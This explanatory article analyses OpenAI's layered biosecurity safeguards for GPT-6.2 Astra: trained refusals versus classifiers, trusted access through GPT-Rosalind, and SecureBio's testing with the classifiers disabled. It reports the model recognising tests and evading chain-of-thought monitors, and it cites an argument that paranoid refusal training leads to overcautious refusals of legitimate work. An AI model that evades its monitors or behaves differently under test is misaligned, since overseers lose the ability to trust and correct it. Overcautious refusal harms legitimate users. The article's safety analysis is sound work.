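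It is unclear whether this is the same problem that SecureBio found. Jailbreaks overcome refusals, but the initial variant seldom refused the screening requests to begin with. Moving the refusal boundary could help with both, because an attacker has more to overcome when the model treats a subject as forbidden. It could also make the model refuse legitimate questions near the boundary more often.

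GPT-6 Astra made large gains in jailbreak resistance, but its successor lost some of them two months later. Such gains can shrink whenever a developer trains a new version. The developer can keep the same classifier policy across models, but it has to teach and test refusals again for each one.

OpenAI wrote that it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to the two models. The card covers safety training, resistance to jailbreaks, and real-time safeguards as separate parts of this protection. OpenAI also strengthened its defenses against unauthorized distillation, in which someone trains another model on GPT's answers. A copy made this way would run without OpenAI's classifiers.

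Mowshowitz was more worried about two other findings. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. A model that recognizes a test may refuse more than usual, or refuse less because it expects no real harm, which makes its refusal scores harder to interpret. The evasion of monitors continues a trend that OpenAI had already reported for GPT-6 Astra.

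### Who gets trusted access for biology

Few users will get an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers off. The main exceptions would be people with trusted access, who need more detailed help than OpenAI gives the public. OpenAI's main product for them is GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life-sciences research.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a preview limited to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. They had to be working on beneficial uses and have strong security and governance. OpenAI has since opened several routes to the models:

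- Since September 11, eligible organizations anywhere in the world can apply through the trusted access program, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). They also get newer Rosalind models as OpenAI releases them.
- Eligible academic laboratories can apply for access at OpenAI's expense. It announced this plan on October 15 in OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.
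- Developers of defenses against biological threats can apply for sponsored access, and selected US government and allied teams can get access for approved public health and biodefense work. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* covers both groups.

Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds tools that screen DNA orders, is among the first users in the biodefense program. A company like this may need to study how a dangerous order could get past screening, so a model that refuses all questions about evading screening could obstruct the people trying to prevent it. A vetting process can at least check the organization, since the model can't verify who is asking.

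GPT-Rosalind-6 is the newest model in the series. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026) covers useful work in medicinal chemistry and genomics as well as dangerous capabilities. The tests of dangerous capabilities include troubleshooting virology experiments, which a vaccine laboratory might also want help with.

### What loosens and what remains

Under OpenAI's 2025 plans for trusted access, a vetted vaccine laboratory could learn the specific fix for the failing virus experiment but could not get help turning the virus into a weapon. OpenAI can loosen the limit through the classifiers or the model's training. It seems to have changed the training, at least in part, for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it trained further from GPT-5.5. OpenAI says the model receives the same model-level safety training outside biology, which suggests that its training within biology differs.

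OpenAI keeps some safeguards for these users even though it vets them. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it lists trained boundaries against harmful biological and cyber assistance, along with monitoring, review, the power to revoke access, and security controls. The GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum also has sections on trust-based access, model behavior, and system safeguards.

### Why looser classifiers make training matter more

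If OpenAI disables the classifiers for an approved laboratory, only the model itself can withhold a harmful answer when a user asks for one. OpenAI can still detect misuse afterward and revoke access, but the user may already have the information.

Suppose a thief takes over a scientist's account at a vetted laboratory where the classifiers are off. The account looks trustworthy because the laboratory passed its checks. If the thief asked for help evading DNA screening, the initial GPT-6.2 variant would have refused about one request in 48, while the updated variant would probably refuse at once. An insider could misuse a genuine account in the same way, and no amount of vetting beforehand can rule that out.

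The same reasoning applies when a jailbreak defeats the classifiers. If an attacker sent 1,000 requests and a disguise got 50 of them past the classifiers, a model that refuses 2.1% of those would refuse about one and engage with the other 49. The disguise might also mislead a model with stronger training, but if that model still refused 90% of the 50, it would engage with only five.

These risks are smaller if OpenAI loosens the classifiers selectively. For a vetted laboratory, its monitor could allow high-risk dual-use help but still block weaponization, so it would still check a request to evade DNA screening. This depends on the monitor classifying difficult cases correctly, and a laboratory whose legitimate work is close to weaponization, such as one that tests screening tools, would still have trouble getting help.

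### OpenAI's account of the whole system

The day after it released GPT-6.2, OpenAI described its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle", OpenAI divides its protections among three stages. During research, it contains models in isolated environments. When its staff begin using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. Once the public has access, it protects against misuse and misalignment at a much larger scale.

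According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, at the research stage OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection. The work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

Comparing refusals with classifiers leaves out the danger from railfree models, which have neither. Isolation and security have to protect those copies instead. The two pandemic experts, for example, worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group.

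Misuse by the public falls under the third stage. OpenAI summarizes its methods across all three stages as model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Trained behavior is thus one of several protections, so OpenAI can argue that a weakness in one need not make the product unsafe.

### The case for judging the system as a whole

SecureBio's results support that argument in one important respect. Members of the public would have used a production variant, and all three production variants refused every request on the screening task. A test with classifiers off is meant to find weaknesses, and its results can mislead anyone who assumes the public product behaves the same way. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute likewise warns that the results of its hacking tests, which it ran with cyber safeguards disabled, do not reflect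 public use.

Filters are also quicker to correct than trained behavior, as the change in Opus 5.5 within a week suggests, and very strong trained refusals may have side effects. The forum writer simeon_c (2026) argues in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that* that a model needs something close to paranoia to resist determined jailbreakers, and that this can spread to anything remotely connected with the forbidden subject. simeon_c blames such training for a model's misaligned behavior that frustrated simeon_c's cofounder. One incident can't establish the cause, and the post's comparison with human trauma is speculative. But if the argument is right, training a model to refuse more firmly could make it less reliable in legitimate work. A classifier that wrongly blocks an answer doesn't change how the model behaves elsewhere.

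### SecureBio's case for strong trained refusals

SecureBio doesn't dispute that the production system worked. It argues that trained safeguards remain an important layer because attackers could bypass the classifiers with a jailbreak, and OpenAI could disable them for trusted access. The production variants' 100% score would not apply in either case.

The changes in Grok 4.7 add another reason. A developer can loosen a filter after release, deliberately or by mistake, and users may have no warning. Strong trained refusals would limit the damage until someone noticed the change.

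The best results seem to come from combining trained and system-level safeguards. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the top models on BioTIER used both and refused more than 90% of high-risk prompts.

On balance, SecureBio's argument is stronger for the gravest requests, where trained refusals hinder legitimate users little. It is weaker for ordinary dual-use research, because if OpenAI trained a model to refuse every detailed question about virology, it would lose much of the benefit of trusted access or have to maintain a separate model for approved laboratories. Training the model to firmly refuse weaponization requests, and using adjustable filters for dual-use work, would address most of SecureBio's concern and still allow vaccine research.

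After the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied a variant whose own refusals worked, even though the production blocks were already stopping every request on the screening task. It could do this before the release because it had let SecureBio test the model with the classifiers off. GovAI counts such pre-release evaluations as a safeguard because they inform the decision to release and the design of the other protections. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the evaluation found a failure that the production system would have hidden until someone got past the classifiers or OpenAI turned them off.
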